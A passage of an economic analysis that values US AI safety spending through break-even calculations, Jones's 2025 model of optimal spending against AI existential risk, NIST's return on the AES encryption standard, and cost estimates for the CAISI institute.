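When nobody knows how much a program reduces a risk, an analyst can calculate how much it would have to reduce the risk to break even. The required fall in probability, an example of what HM Treasury calls a switching value, is the program's cost divided by the loss it aims to prevent. A $100 million program aimed at preventing a $1 trillion loss breaks even if it lowers the probability of that loss by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. A draft bill would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

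| Size of the loss | Required fall in probability | Share of the risk to remove, if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 percentage point | 100% |
| $100 billion | 0.1 points | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 points | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 0.001 points | 0.1% |

At OMB's 7% discount rate, a loss ten years from now counts for about half as much, so the required reduction in risk roughly doubles. If only a quarter of the trillion-dollar loss would fall on Americans, an appraisal that counts only benefits to US citizens would require four times the reduction. Any reduction from precautions that developers would have taken anyway doesn't count toward this requirement.

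Several programs can also claim credit for the same reduction. If 100 programs each claim to have cut the same risk by 0.01 percentage points, their claims add up to one percentage point. If the risk was only 0.5% to begin with, at least half of the claimed reduction can't be real.

Suppose a safety program lowers the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.99%. Nobody could check such a small change against experience, because even the chance of getting through a century without a disaster would rise only from 36.6% to 37.0%.

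The main weakness of break-even analysis is that almost any program passes if the assumed loss is large enough. Someone defending a useless project can raise the loss from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, which makes the required risk reduction ten times smaller. The method is therefore better for ruling programs out than for choosing between them. To break even, a $100 million program aimed at a $10 billion loss has to eliminate a 1% risk entirely, which few programs could do. For larger losses, the case for a program depends mainly on whether it has a believable way to reduce the risk at all.

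### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, goes further and calculates the best level of spending. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone, which arrives after about ten years. Jones assumes that AI development continues, that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that people care only about their own lives. The best level of spending then satisfies

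*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. With what Jones considers low values for the other two, 0.01 for *η* and 1% for *δ*, the right side comes to 1.8%. That would justify spending nearly 1.8% of GDP.

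But *η* and *δ* change with spending, so Jones also solves a version that accounts for this. In it, the baseline risk is 1%, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
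| Money can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The spending is worthwhile in the model because a third of a percentage point of everyone's remaining life is valued so highly.

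The results look robust unless spending is much less effective than in the baseline. In the model, the benefit-cost ratio for the first dollar is roughly the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, times the number of years, times what people would pay to remove that risk. Jones's approximation for the baseline is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3:1, and the exact formula gives about 4:1. Optimal spending is zero if the ratio is below 1:1, which happens if the risk is below about 0.24% or if a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk. Lowering that share from 20% to 15% therefore cuts optimal spending from 7.2% of GDP to zero, and nobody knows the share anywhere near that precisely.

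Jones deals with the uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The average justified spending is 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs justify spending at least 1%, but 33% justify spending nothing. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose. For example, Jones assumes, without data, that the share of the risk removed by spending a year's GDP is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 99%. The range for the risk itself, from 0 to 2%, is cautious compared with a survey of over 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate, also a matter of opinion, was 5% or 10% depending on the question.

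It is also hard to tell from the model what to buy. Jones compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by working and shopping less, to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. "Spending" on AI risk could likewise include income lost by developing AI more slowly. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 30,000 times the US center's budget. If safety research received that much quickly, a good part of it would go into higher pay.

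Jones therefore makes a stronger case for increasing spending than for any particular amount. Current budgets are so small that the relevant ratio is the one on the first dollar, which is well above 1:1 under the baseline assumptions.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also reach a very high number, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk from AI, even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Because that figure is the value of removing the risk completely, a program that removes a small part of it is worth far less. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering its incentives to help them. If such an AI might leave people unharmed, the risk in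 the model should be lower.

### What NIST's encryption standard suggests

Standards are easier to value because they have users who can describe the alternatives. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, is a method of scrambling data used by governments and companies around the world. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), a study NIST paid for, estimated its return. According to NIST, the most conservative estimate was 29:1 and the estimate for the whole economy was 1,976:1. NIST's director called this an "outstanding return on investment".

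The study had an explicit counterfactual. According to CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard*, it estimated what industry would have had to spend, without NIST's support, to develop and adopt a strong successor to the previous standard. The estimate came from a survey of encryption users and of companies that build encryption into products. This approach avoids guessing how many break-ins AES prevented, which would be as hard as estimating the probability of an AI disaster.

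But adding up the answers can exaggerate the saving. Suppose 1,000 companies each say they would have spent $1 million developing their own cipher, for a total of $1 billion. If one group of companies would have developed a good cipher for $20 million and let everyone use it, NIST saved industry only $20 million in development costs. Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, similarly says that industry would have accepted other algorithms. He knew the alternatives well, as a cryptographer whose own design lost the competition to become AES. He still agreed that the benefits of a common, trusted standard exceed its cost "by orders of magnitude".

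The larger estimate is 68 times the smaller one and depends on extending the survey answers to the rest of the economy. Leech, Ferris and Scott devote an appendix of the journal version to that extrapolation. AES is also one of the most successful standards NIST has produced, so its return is a poor guide to the return on the next one.

NIST could similarly ask AI developers what they would have to spend to get the information from its safety tests elsewhere. This would be useful for routine security tests, which companies want anyway, but it would work badly for tests of dangerous abilities. A developer might pay nothing for a result that could delay a release, even if everyone else would benefit from knowing it.

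### Valuing uncertain benefits and costing a goal

Supporters of safety work can fairly reply that an uncertain benefit still has a value, and that leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero. Suppose a $100 million program has a 50% chance of achieving nothing and a 50% chance of cutting the probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.04 percentage points. The expected benefit is $200 million, a return of 2:1, and zero would be a worse estimate. But someone has to justify the 0.04, and a program's own staff have a strong incentive to be optimistic.

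A government can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding what it wants a safety institute to do and then looking for the cheapest way to do it. IFP, a Washington think tank, did the first part of this for CAISI by estimating the cost of the tasks the government had already assigned it.

| Task | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
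| Monitor AI and run evaluations | 13.7 |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Total with computing, contractors and other staff | up to 84 |

Congress can question each of these lines, which it couldn't do with a ratio of 1,976:1. The $28 million request is a third of the upper total, so either IFP's estimate is too high or the center won't be able to do all of its work. A list of costs doesn't show that the tasks are worth doing, because that depends on a judgment about how much risk the public should accept.

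Once the goal is fixed, cost-effectiveness can help in choosing between programs. If one team spends $5 million and finds 10 serious flaws that developers then fix, the cost is $500,000 per flaw. If another spends $8 million and finds 20, the cost is $400,000 per flaw. But the comparison also depends on which flaws developers would have found without the teams. If they would have found 15 of the second team's flaws but none of the first team's, the second team's cost rises to $1.6 million per additional flaw.

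Any such measure can distort the work. A team that wants a low cost per flaw will look for flaws that are easy to find. CMS raised the same problem about judging its fraud investigators by the money they recover. An institute could reduce the problem by having outsiders grade the severity of each flaw, and by recording whether the developer already knew about it and what the developer changed as a result.
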